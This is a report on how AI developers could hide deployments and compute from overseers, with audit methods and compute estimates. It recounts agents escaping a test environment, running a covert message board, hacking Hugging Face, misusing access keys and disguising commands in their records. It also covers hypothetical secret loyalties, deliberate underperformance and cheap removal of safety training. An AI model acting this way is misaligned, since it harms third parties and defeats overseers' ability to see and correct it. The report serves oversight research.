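# Shadow deployments and unrecorded compute as gaps in the oversight of AI developers

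## What shadow deployments and unrecorded compute are

A shadow deployment is an AI system that a company runs, or has others run for it, with its leadership's knowledge, but that is missing from the records its overseers see. Unrecorded compute is a wider category that covers any computing work, or any chips doing it, missing from those records. Both matter because people outside an AI developer cannot watch its machines directly. Regulators, auditors and government institutes mostly rely on what the company gives them, such as usage reports, lists of models and extracts from logs. If the company's leaders can also run work that never enters those documents, an auditor may confirm that every entry is true and still miss a system.

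### Chips, models and records

An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing the huge numbers of multiplications and additions in AI models at the same time. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind. A cluster is a group of these chips linked by fast cables so they can work on the same job. The largest developers have clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

Developers create a model by training it. Over weeks or months, chips process a large body of text or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The weights are stored as a very large file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Inference is running the model to produce output, whether an answer for a customer or code for the company's own engineers.

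A workload is any job that runs on the chips, such as a training run, a batch of inference or a test. Software on the cluster normally keeps a log, an automatic record of who started which job, when, on which chips and for how long. Much of what a company tells outsiders about its computing is based on these logs.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Companies routinely use models internally before releasing them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before release, and it finished Voice Engine, a speech model, more than a year before opening it to the public. An internal deployment is a shadow deployment only if it is missing from the records that overseers see.

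### The three forms

Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips, and 1,000 of them do work that appears in no record that outsiders see. This can happen in more than one way.

If a company with 100,000 chips uses 1,000 of them for unrecorded work, that work may be an unregistered workload, which is a job on a known cluster that nobody entered in the records. The overseers then have the correct chip count but are wrong about what 1% of the chips did. Or the 1,000 chips may form a side cluster, a group of chips whose existence or use the company has not declared. The overseers then believe the company has 99,000 chips, and the records for those chips can be completely accurate.

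Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the policy institute RAND on how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. They treat accounting for the use of known data centers and ruling out hidden ones as separate goals. These goals need different evidence, because measurements on known machines can expose an unregistered workload, but a hidden data center has to be found before anyone can take measurements there.

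An unlisted model copy is a copy or altered version that does not appear on the company's list of models. Copying weights leaves the original in place, and a stored copy uses almost no computing power, so a count of chips and jobs would not reveal it. Such copies can arise without bad intent. Stix and colleagues note that some companies appear to let staff train models further for their own purposes, which produces variants that are hard to track. Researchers also work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An unlisted copy of one of these would worry an overseer far more than an unlisted variant with its safeguards intact.

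Shadow deployments and unrecorded compute can occur together. A copy of a model needs chips to run, so a working shadow deployment will often pair an unlisted copy with an unregistered workload or a side cluster. A secret training run uses unrecorded compute from the start, but it involves no deployment until someone uses the resulting model.

In this report, a shadow deployment is one that a company's management keeps from outsiders. Software engineers use the same term for running a new version of a program beside the old one, feeding it a copy of the live traffic, comparing the results and discarding the new version's answers. Users don't notice the test, and the company has no reason to hide it. Corporate IT departments use a similar term, "shadow AI", for employees' use of AI tools without management's knowledge or approval, such as pasting a contract into a public chatbot.

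AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, can also start work that no human ordered. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes how internal OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into another company's database. In such cases, leaders who don't know what their agents are doing want accurate logs and will help an investigator read them. Shadow deployments are a different problem because the leaders who run them have the opposite interest and also control the logs.

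### Why leaders might want one

Most of the plausible reasons are commercial. AI companies guard technical information closely, and every report to an outsider gives it another chance to leak. When OpenAI published internal figures on pretraining, the long first stage of training, its chief scientist conceded in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of where the company stood. Laboratories typically treat such data as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

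Speed is another reason. If listing a system triggers tests and reviews, a team in a hurry will be tempted to run it first and list it later. Safeguards often reduce what a model can do, so Stix and colleagues expect pressure to use weaker safeguards inside the company than outside. If leaders know about such shortcuts and don't stop them, the company has a shadow deployment, even if nobody decided to set one up.

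Competition also gives companies a reason to keep models internal. Stix and colleagues argue that the most valuable use of a very capable model may be to automate AI research itself. A company that could go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions might earn more by keeping the model than by selling access to it, and withholding it would also deny rivals the benefit. Hiding the model from overseers is a further step, but a company that expects a "winner takes all" race has a reason to take it, since anything an overseer learns may reach a competitor or lead to a delay.

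A darker motive for hiding AI systems is to gain power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state. Two of the mechanisms it describes are directly relevant to hidden systems.

One risk is exclusive access to AI models. As models become more dangerous, companies will restrict who may use them, but these restrictions may not apply to a chief executive, who can demand unmonitored access on grounds such as productivity or legal liability. Senior figures can also use their influence to direct more of the company's computing power to their own projects. Once AI systems do the research, fewer employees will need access. Forethought concludes that a handful of people could have far stronger capabilities than anyone else realises, and could even instruct a loyal model to underperform on outside tests.

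The other mechanism is the secret loyalty, in which a model appears to serve its users while working for someone else's interests. In Forethought's scenario, an executive orders an obedient AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models pass it on to their successors, and systems descended from them eventually work in the government and the armed forces. Forethought granted in April 2025 that this would be hard to do unnoticed with the technology of the time, because it took a great deal of technical work and the resulting deception was easy to discover. The executive in the scenario also has a reason to keep poor records, because training the loyalty into a model uses chips, and a full and honest account of the company's training runs would include that one.

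Stix and colleagues describe a less deliberate version, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model and gradually shift from using it for company business to using it for their own ends. Ordinary corporate abuse needs people to carry it out and leaves a paper trail, but here the AI system does the subordinates' work. Stix and colleagues add that a burst of progress might come almost entirely from better software, in which case outsiders would not see the large hardware purchases that have so far served as a signal.

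Both scenarios are hypothetical and depend on AI far more capable than what existed in early 2025. Forethought notes broad disagreement about whether and when AI will surpass human experts. An obvious objection to disclosure rules is that a leader bent on seizing power could remove them first. Forethought replies that one person cannot remove some safeguards, and that many people who would misuse such a chance would do so only if it came to them without effort. It therefore wants companies to tell outsiders who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute. The commercial motives are the stronger reason to expect gaps in the records, however, because they don't depend on a coup or superhuman AI.

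### Why staff have been the main check

Until now, a large secret project at an AI company has needed many people to keep the secret. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical papers for three models. OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computing. Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. The companies defined "contributor" differently, and the counts probably leave out many people who could have noticed something, such as those who build and maintain data centers.

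Baker and colleagues also list which employees would have information about each kind of violation. Their list has no specific entry for unlisted copies; the closest is false declarations about models and their outputs. The last column below is inferred from their list, on the assumption that AI systems have taken over research, cluster operations and office work.

| Form | People who would know, following Baker and colleagues | People left after automation |
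|---|---|---|
| Unregistered workload on a known cluster | Researchers and engineers on the hidden job, or on a declared job altered to cover for it; executives and managers who order or coordinate it; anyone who defeats the monitoring; staff who manage the cluster | The leaders who order it |
| Side cluster | Researchers, leaders and anyone who defeats the monitoring, as above; designers of the cluster; construction, maintenance and security staff; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; finance, procurement and legal staff | The leaders; builders, technicians and guards; people at the suppliers |
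| Unlisted model copy | Researchers and engineers who could notice a false account of a model's origin or outputs; leaders who order it; anyone who defeats the checks | The leaders who order it |

The more people know about a secret project, the more likely it is that one of them will tell an outsider. If each person who knows had a one per cent chance of telling in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* people tells would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 94 per cent for 287 people, the number on the GPT-4 paper, and a little under 10 per cent for ten people. The one per cent is invented, and people who share a secret do not decide independently, because loyalty, fear and surveillance affect them all together. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they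 remain. They also warn that a violator could confine the work to a small, carefully vetted group.

Automation reduces the number of people who know about a project. Researchers and engineers appear in every row, and their work is what AI companies are most eager to automate. Transformer reports that over 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code was written by Claude by June 2026, and that OpenAI had raised the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. Neither figure shows that people have left, but an engineer who directs ten agents may now be doing what used to take a team. That engineer still knows what the project is for, while the rest of the team would no longer know enough about it to report anything.

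Some people would remain involved even if AI could do all the engineering. Baker and colleagues mention organisational leaders, staff who build and maintain data centers, and human overseers of AI deployments. Their involvement is a real safeguard against a side cluster, since someone has to build it and deliver the chips. It helps much less with an unregistered workload, because a technician can replace a faulty part in a known building without learning what job was running on it. Overseers of deployments can report only on the systems they are assigned to oversee.

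As a partial substitute, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring that AI systems that work as engineers be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. They concede that leaders could have this behaviour removed, but argue that whoever removed it might disclose it. That argument holds only as long as the leaders need another person to remove it.

Baker and colleagues wrote about large projects, by which they mean thousands of chips over several months. The invented company's 1,000 hidden chips are fewer than that, and a job of that size would need fewer accomplices.

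### The situation in late 2026

According to several accounts, the strongest AI systems are now unavailable to the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report dated 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they had released and were struggling to make them safe enough for release. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new models.

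The sources are anonymous, but neither company disputed the gap in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's own figures also suggest a gap. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the company's graph as showing a large jump in pretraining from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. He cautions that the measure covers only pretraining and so misses at least half of the picture.

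The companies acknowledge that they have internal models, and OpenAI has published a measurement of one, so these reports are not evidence of a shadow deployment. They do show that the systems an overseer would most want to know about can now be discovered only through the company's records and staff. Much of what the public learned that week came from insiders. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly.

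This reporting has revealed no case in which a laboratory's leadership hid a frontier system from its overseers. Forethought and Stix et al. argue from hypothetical examples, and neither Mills nor Transformer describes such a case. The closest recorded examples are delays in disclosure. An Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Transformer found that OpenAI disclosed one internal model's misbehaviour at least ten weeks after it happened. Companies were mostly free to withhold such information at the time, and later disclosure laws still leave them wide discretion. The lack of a known case is mildly reassuring about the past, when hundreds of people would have had to stay silent, but it is weak evidence about a company where only ten would have to.

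## Why a company's own logs cannot show that they are complete

If automation leaves few people who could report a hidden system, an overseer has to rely more heavily on the company's records. Those records are correct if everything in them is as described, and complete if nothing that belongs in them is missing. An outsider can check correctness by examining the entries, but cannot check completeness this way because missing items have no entry to examine. Most of a developer's records are automatic, which makes them look more reliable than a manager's word, but the software that writes them is configured by employees who answer to the company's leaders.

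### One job and the records it leaves

Suppose a research team at the example company, the invented developer with 100,000 chips, tests a new version of a model overnight on 1,000 of them. This job normally leaves traces in five places.

The team first requests chips from the job scheduler, a program that assigns chips to jobs and writes the cluster's job log. The cluster's administrators set the scheduler's rules and can run work outside it. They have legitimate reasons to do so, such as testing repaired machines.

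The chips then load the model's weights from storage. The storage system can record in a weight-access log which account read the file and when. The security team decides which files this log covers and which accounts are exempt. The log does not record what the account did with the weights afterwards.

Staff requests to the model normally pass through an inference gateway, a program that checks the sender's permission, forwards the request and records it. The engineers who run the gateway can turn off logging for an account, for instance to protect confidential legal work. The gateway also has no record of requests that reach a model by another route, as often happens in research.

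The list of models depends most on human judgement, because someone on the research team has to decide that a new version counts as a separate model and enter it. Training produces many intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and a list of all of them would be too long to be useful. Whoever sets the rule for what counts as a model therefore also decides which versions can be left off the list.

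Finally, accountants record the company's spending in the finance ledger. Outside auditors already examine this ledger, and suppliers usually hold a matching copy of each invoice. But a single job rarely has its own payment. Running another job overnight on chips the company already owns only makes the electricity bill slightly larger. The finance department also chooses how finely to divide costs between projects.

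Comparing these records can expose careless omissions. If the scheduler shows 1,000 busy chips and nobody can name the model that ran on them, an auditor has reason to investigate. Deliberate omissions are harder to catch this way, because the same chief executive can instruct the administrators, the security team, the engineers, the researchers and the accountants. Their records may agree only because they all followed the same instruction.

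### What an append-only log proves

One common way to make a log more trustworthy is to make it append-only, so that people can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without detection. The usual method relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it:

fingerprintₙ = H(fingerprintₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

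In a simplified example, each log entry is the number of chips a job used. The company computes each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the new entry and keeping the last three digits. The chain starts from 0, and the company logs three jobs that used 512, 64 and 200 chips.

| Log handed to the verifier | Entries | Fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 512, 64, 200 | 512, 648, **736** |
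| Second entry changed | 512, 6, 200 | 512, 590, **330** |
| Second entry removed | 512, 200 | 512, **784** |

Suppose the company gave the verifier, the outside party checking its declarations, the number 736 on the day of the third job. If the company later hands over an altered log, the verifier recalculates the chain, gets 330 or 784, and knows the log has changed. This toy function is easy to cheat, because many other sets of entries also end in 736. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint. The verifier must also receive each fingerprint promptly and keep it, or the company could rewrite the whole log and calculate a new chain.

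Suppose the company ran a fourth job, on 1,000 chips, and never logged it. The entries are still 512, 64 and 200, and the final fingerprint is still 736. A company that had run only three jobs would hand over the same log, so no calculation on the log can distinguish the two companies, however good the hash function is.

An append-only log can give more assurance that it is complete when something outside it forces people to make entries. For example, websites prove their identity with digital certificates, and since 2018 Google's Chrome has rejected newly issued public certificates that lack proof of entry in public logs. Someone can still create an unlogged certificate, but it is of little use. The equivalent for AI would be chips that cannot run unlogged work, which would require changes to the hardware.

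Requiring one log entry for every chip in every hour would also help, because a missing entry would leave a visible gap. To hide a job, the company would have to falsely record the chip as idle or busy with something else, and a measurement on the chip might disprove that record. This works only for chips the verifier knows about.

### How auditors and nuclear inspectors look for omissions

Financial auditors have long dealt with this problem. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Its standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, lists the claims that managers make, openly or by implication, when they present accounts. Two separate claims on that list are existence, meaning that the recorded assets and debts are real, and completeness, meaning that the accounts include everything they should.

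To test whether recorded sales are real, an auditor picks sales from the ledger and looks for the delivery note and payment behind each one. To test whether any sales are missing, the auditor works in the opposite direction, picking delivery notes from the warehouse and looking for the matching sale in the ledger. The PCAOB's standard on sampling, AS 2315, warns that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. The sample has to come from a source that contains the omitted items.

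The best-known test of this kind is the search for unrecorded liabilities. Companies are often tempted to understate their debts, so auditors examine the payments made in the weeks after the end of the financial year. If a company paid $2 million on 20 January for electricity it used in December, it owed that money on 31 December, and the auditor checks whether the year-end accounts include the debt. The search works because suppliers want to be paid, so most hidden debts eventually show up as payments. No supplier is waiting to be paid for an unrecorded job on a company's own chips, so an auditor of computing has to find another source of evidence that the job would necessarily affect.

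Nuclear inspectors distinguish between the correctness and the completeness of a state's declaration. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It can test correctness by measuring the declared material and accounting for what came in and went out. To test completeness, it has to look for material and activities that the state never declared.

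Iraq showed why the second task matters. Until 1991 the agency's routine inspections concentrated on declared material. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret uranium enrichment programme. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, which they had visited regularly, and some at sites Iraq had never declared. An AI company could likewise run an unregistered workload on a known cluster or build an undeclared cluster elsewhere.

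In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol. States that accept it give the agency more information and give its inspectors access to more places. For some states with the protocol in force, the agency concludes each year that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, but for states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and no protocol, its conclusion covers only *declared* material. Similarly, an audit that starts from an AI company's job list can support conclusions only about the jobs on that list.

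### What a random sample can find

A test that starts from the job list cannot find a job that is missing from it, however large the sample. Suppose the example company uses 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for an unlisted job. A verifier picks 300 entries from the list and confirms that every one is accurate. The verifier has no chance of finding the unlisted job this way, and checking every entry would not change that.

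Suppose the verifier picks 300 chips at random and checks each one at a random moment. If the hidden job runs all the time, each check has a 1% chance of landing on it. The chance that all 300 checks miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one lands on the job is about 95%.

| What the verifier samples 300 times | What is hidden | Chance that one check lands on it | Chance of at least one hit |
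|---|---|---|---|
| Entries on the job list | Any unlisted job | 0 | 0 |
| Chips at random moments | A job running constantly on 1,000 of 100,000 known chips | 1% | 95% |
| Chips at random moments | The same job, running a tenth of the time | 0.1% | 26% |
| Chips at random moments | A side cluster of 1,000 chips, with only 99,000 declared | 0 | 0 |

The 95% figure holds only if the verifier can always tell what a chip is running. If the verifier recognises hidden work only half the time, the chance of detection falls to about 78%. The verifier also has to choose which chips to check and when, without the company knowing in advance.

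The random sample of chips is drawn from a list that the company also supplied, so the test would miss the side cluster in the last row if the company left it off that list. The test would also miss a stored copy of a model.

### What OpenAI's records missed in 2026

OpenAI's agent incidents provide unusually detailed public evidence about a leading developer's records. Because these incidents were not shadow deployments, they show how well such records work when management supports the investigators.

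The most serious case was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI says that agents first wrote a file to an internal software server on 20 April 2026. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes, and the server became an unofficial message board.

OpenAI's own timeline suggests that some staff noticed the problem and that little happened as a result, although The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* says they "didn't notice for weeks". Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test and the message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.

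The server failed on 4 July, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand how important the agents' messages were. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July, almost ten weeks after the first note and four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

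Much of the evidence was already in OpenAI's files, so this was largely a failure to read records and act on them. OpenAI concedes that it had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding work and given less attention to research workloads. It claims its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Even in an emergency, OpenAI's own account of what was running missed a model. By 23 July the company had reports that every workload using the responsible family of internal models had been shut down. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

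### An outside test of the records

Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises, with the company's permission, investigating the agents' behaviour. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a real test of completeness.

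The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which are step-by-step records of an agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the set might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates. It had found these with a simpler search for agents that had used the message board.

METR then took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. Auditors look for omissions in the same way, by starting with evidence and checking whether the record includes it. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts had small gaps, so they captured only a little over 90% of that activity.

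The result is good, but the test had limits. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and METR could request data but could not search the company's systems itself. Agents had also exchanged information through other services, and a sample from the main board could not include those messages. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the activity in May.

The transcripts were also partly inaccurate. METR estimated that in about 7% of them, agents had disguised commands so that the record showed something other than what had run. All the cases it found were small experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless those monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR received.

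### Discoveries from outside and late disclosures

Outsiders uncovered other incidents through records that OpenAI did not control. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

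Later that month the research lab Transluce found traces on the open web of agents interacting with American government websites and took them to OpenAI. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the activity to OpenAI. An outside trace can therefore show that a record is missing without showing whose it is. Outsiders can also find such traces only if agents act outside the company's own systems. A model that only helped with research inside the company would leave no public traces, such as wiki edits.

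OpenAI has found more cases by reviewing its logs. The review will take months, and the company had notified dozens of organisations by late September, according to Metz, Stone and Bleiberg in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*. One of its models broke into an Australian government website on 18 June. Australia's government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*.

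On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports of unexpected behaviour. Misalignment here means that a model acts against the intentions of the people using or training it. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*.

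Such behaviour can go unnoticed for days or weeks. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes two cases. An unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into its own working summaries on 18 July, and OpenAI discovered this on 9 August. Another model used someone else's access key without permission on 15 May, and OpenAI discovered this ten days later.

A third case may have taken much longer to discover. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that in October 2025 a model uploaded a file in order to cite it. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May 2026 as the discovery date of what appears to be the same case. If it is, the incident went undiscovered for about seven months.

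OpenAI calls its six reports an initial set rather than a comprehensive account of known issues, according to A News. It also cautions that they describe individual instances and do not show how often misalignment occurs, as CNA reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. Under the framework, staff report incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. Readers have no list of the incidents those leaders chose not to investigate further.

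### Two earlier gaps at OpenAI

In two older episodes, people with a formal claim to information apparently did not get it. Both accounts come from press reports that rely on former or unnamed employees.

The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had heard that Microsoft went ahead without approval from the deployment safety board, a joint body of the two companies that was supposed to review new models. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model but, according to later reporting, then acknowledged using an early version of GPT-4 that the board had not reviewed. The board could therefore have recorded every model submitted to it and still had no record of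 this one.

The other episode concerns OpenAI's July 2023 promise to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than humans, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team responsible never received that much and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The public promise set no share for each year and no method of counting. A team that knows only its own allocation cannot work out its percentage without a reliable figure for the whole company.

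### What companies say they log

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers about the models they use internally. One question listed possible safeguards, including keeping logs of all inputs and outputs from internal use for at least 30 days. Only one of the companies whose answers were published selected that option. OpenAI referred to its previous answer, where it said that models at its "Critical" level of capability would need additional safeguards during development, whether or not it released them. It said that it had no such model at the time. That answer does not show whether OpenAI logged internal use of its other models.

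Another company described its approach as "nuanced" and "rigorous" and said that the safeguards depended on the product and the type of harm. One company reported no formal risk management requirements for safety testing before broad internal deployment, while another said it required the same testing effort for internal and external use. One had completed its external safety tests before broad internal deployment, and another completed them only afterwards.

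These are the companies' own descriptions, and a company may log everything but choose not to say so. Even the one clear commitment to logging may not keep records long enough for an investigation. After the first note appeared on the message board, OpenAI took 69 days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A company that kept its records for only 30 days would have deleted that note by then.

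## How much hidden compute would matter

A check that misses 1% of a company's computing is good enough only if nobody could do anything serious with that 1%. Whether 1% is enough depends on the task, because training a frontier model takes vastly more computing than running or modifying one.

Suppose the example company's 100,000 chips are all Nvidia H100s, released in 2022, or chips of similar speed. A month has about 730 hours, so the company has about 73 million chip-hours a month. The 1,000 chips doing unrecorded work account for about 730,000 of them.

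### Training a new model

Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An H100 can in theory do 989 trillion of them per second at the precision most often used for training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed:

1,000 chips × 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.4 × 2.63 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month

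Some AI laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The hidden chips would need about eight years to reach it, by which time the model would be obsolete. The company could do the same run in about a month using all its chips.

The hidden chips could train smaller models, however. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The hidden chips could complete the same training in just under four months. V3 was one of the best openly available models when it came out in December 2024, so a hidden team could build a respectable model from scratch, though it would be about two years behind the frontier.

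The example company is also small by current standards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing stock is equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and tentatively estimates that OpenAI was using a tenth or more of it at the end of 2025. On those figures, 1% of OpenAI's computing would be about 20,000 H100s, which could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in roughly five months. A 1% error margin is therefore much more dangerous at the largest developers.

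### Running agents

A company that already has a strong model doesn't need to train another. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and the number of agents that a group of chips can run at once is roughly:

agents = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

If each chip produces 1,000 tokens per second and each agent needs 50, the hidden chips can run 20,000 agents.

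A good chat service can reach 1,000 tokens per second per chip. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports 1,850 tokens per second for each H800 that generates output in DeepSeek's service, and LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports about 2,800 for each H100. Both figures exclude the chips that process users' input. Over one day in February 2025, DeepSeek's service generated 168 billion tokens on an average of about 1,800 chips, or roughly 1,070 per second per chip with both kinds counted, but each user received only 20 to 22 tokens per second.

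Generating replies faster reduces a chip's total output. Chips work most efficiently when they process many requests together, but each request then takes longer. In one configuration described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 to 200.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, also tested DeepSeek's R1 model at 50 tokens per second per user. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 tokens per second per chip, and *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 for that chip, which has more memory. The test used eight input tokens for every output token, and the figures appear to count both. If they do, 1,000 H100s would serve fewer than 200 users at that speed, and 1,000 H200s would serve about 2,200.

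Agents can be more demanding than chat users because they keep returning to long documents and earlier steps. In a test in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), the median request to one large model had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Servers can reuse most of that input from earlier requests if they have enough memory to store it.

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many a system can serve at an acceptable speed. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer and larger model, Nvidia reports 1.4 agents per H200 and 57.5 per GB300, a much newer chip. Nvidia supplied the GB300 setup, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 setup and warns that there may be more room to improve it. Nvidia gives the minimum speed as 30 tokens per second, but Artificial Analysis gives it as 20.

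| Basis of the estimate | Chip | Agents or users on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed 1,000 tokens per second per chip, 50 per agent | H100 class | 20,000 |
| SemiAnalysis' chat test, 50 tokens per second per user | H100 | under 200 |
| SemiAnalysis' chat test, 50 tokens per second per user | H200 | about 2,200 |
| Artificial Analysis' coding agents, 20 or 30 tokens per second | H200 | 1,400 |
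| Artificial Analysis' coding agents, 20 or 30 tokens per second | GB300 | 57,500 |

So 20,000 agents is a high estimate for H100s. Reaching it would take a moderately sized model and excellent engineering, or agents that work more slowly. The largest models would be even harder to run, since Quilici and colleagues found that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) ran poorly on chips of the H100's generation.

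For comparison, Anthropic's most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The high estimate is two thirds of that number, and 1,400 agents is about 5%. Even 1,400 is more than the 1,254 people Google DeepMind credited for Gemini, although an agent is not equivalent to a researcher.

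### Altering an existing model

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further to change its behaviour, usually takes a tiny fraction of the original computing. DeepSeek used 5,000 of V3's 2.79 million chip-hours for post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Training the same base model to reason at length, which produced R1, took about 147,000 chip-hours, according to the supplement to DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper.

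Removing safeguards can be even cheaper. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed them from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200, using one chip.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per token for each parameter the model uses to process that token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer model, has about 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 49 billion × 1 billion, or 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At the speed assumed above, the hidden chips would finish in 12 minutes.

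| Job | Chip-hours | Time on 1,000 chips | Share of the company's monthly chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 70 million | 8 years | 96% |
| All of V3's training | 2.79 million | 3.8 months | 3.8% |
| R1's reasoning training | 147,000 | 6 days | 0.2% |
| V3's post-training | 5,000 | 5 hours | 0.007% |
| Fine-tuning V4 Pro on a billion tokens | about 200 | 12 minutes | 0.0003% |

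The last two jobs are too small to detect by comparing the company's total capacity with its declared work. An overseer would need other evidence, such as a record of who opened the weights or a test of the altered model.

### How developers divide their computing

Final training runs attract the most attention but use a small part of a developer's computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic training data and other research. Inference cost a further $1.8 billion, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI.

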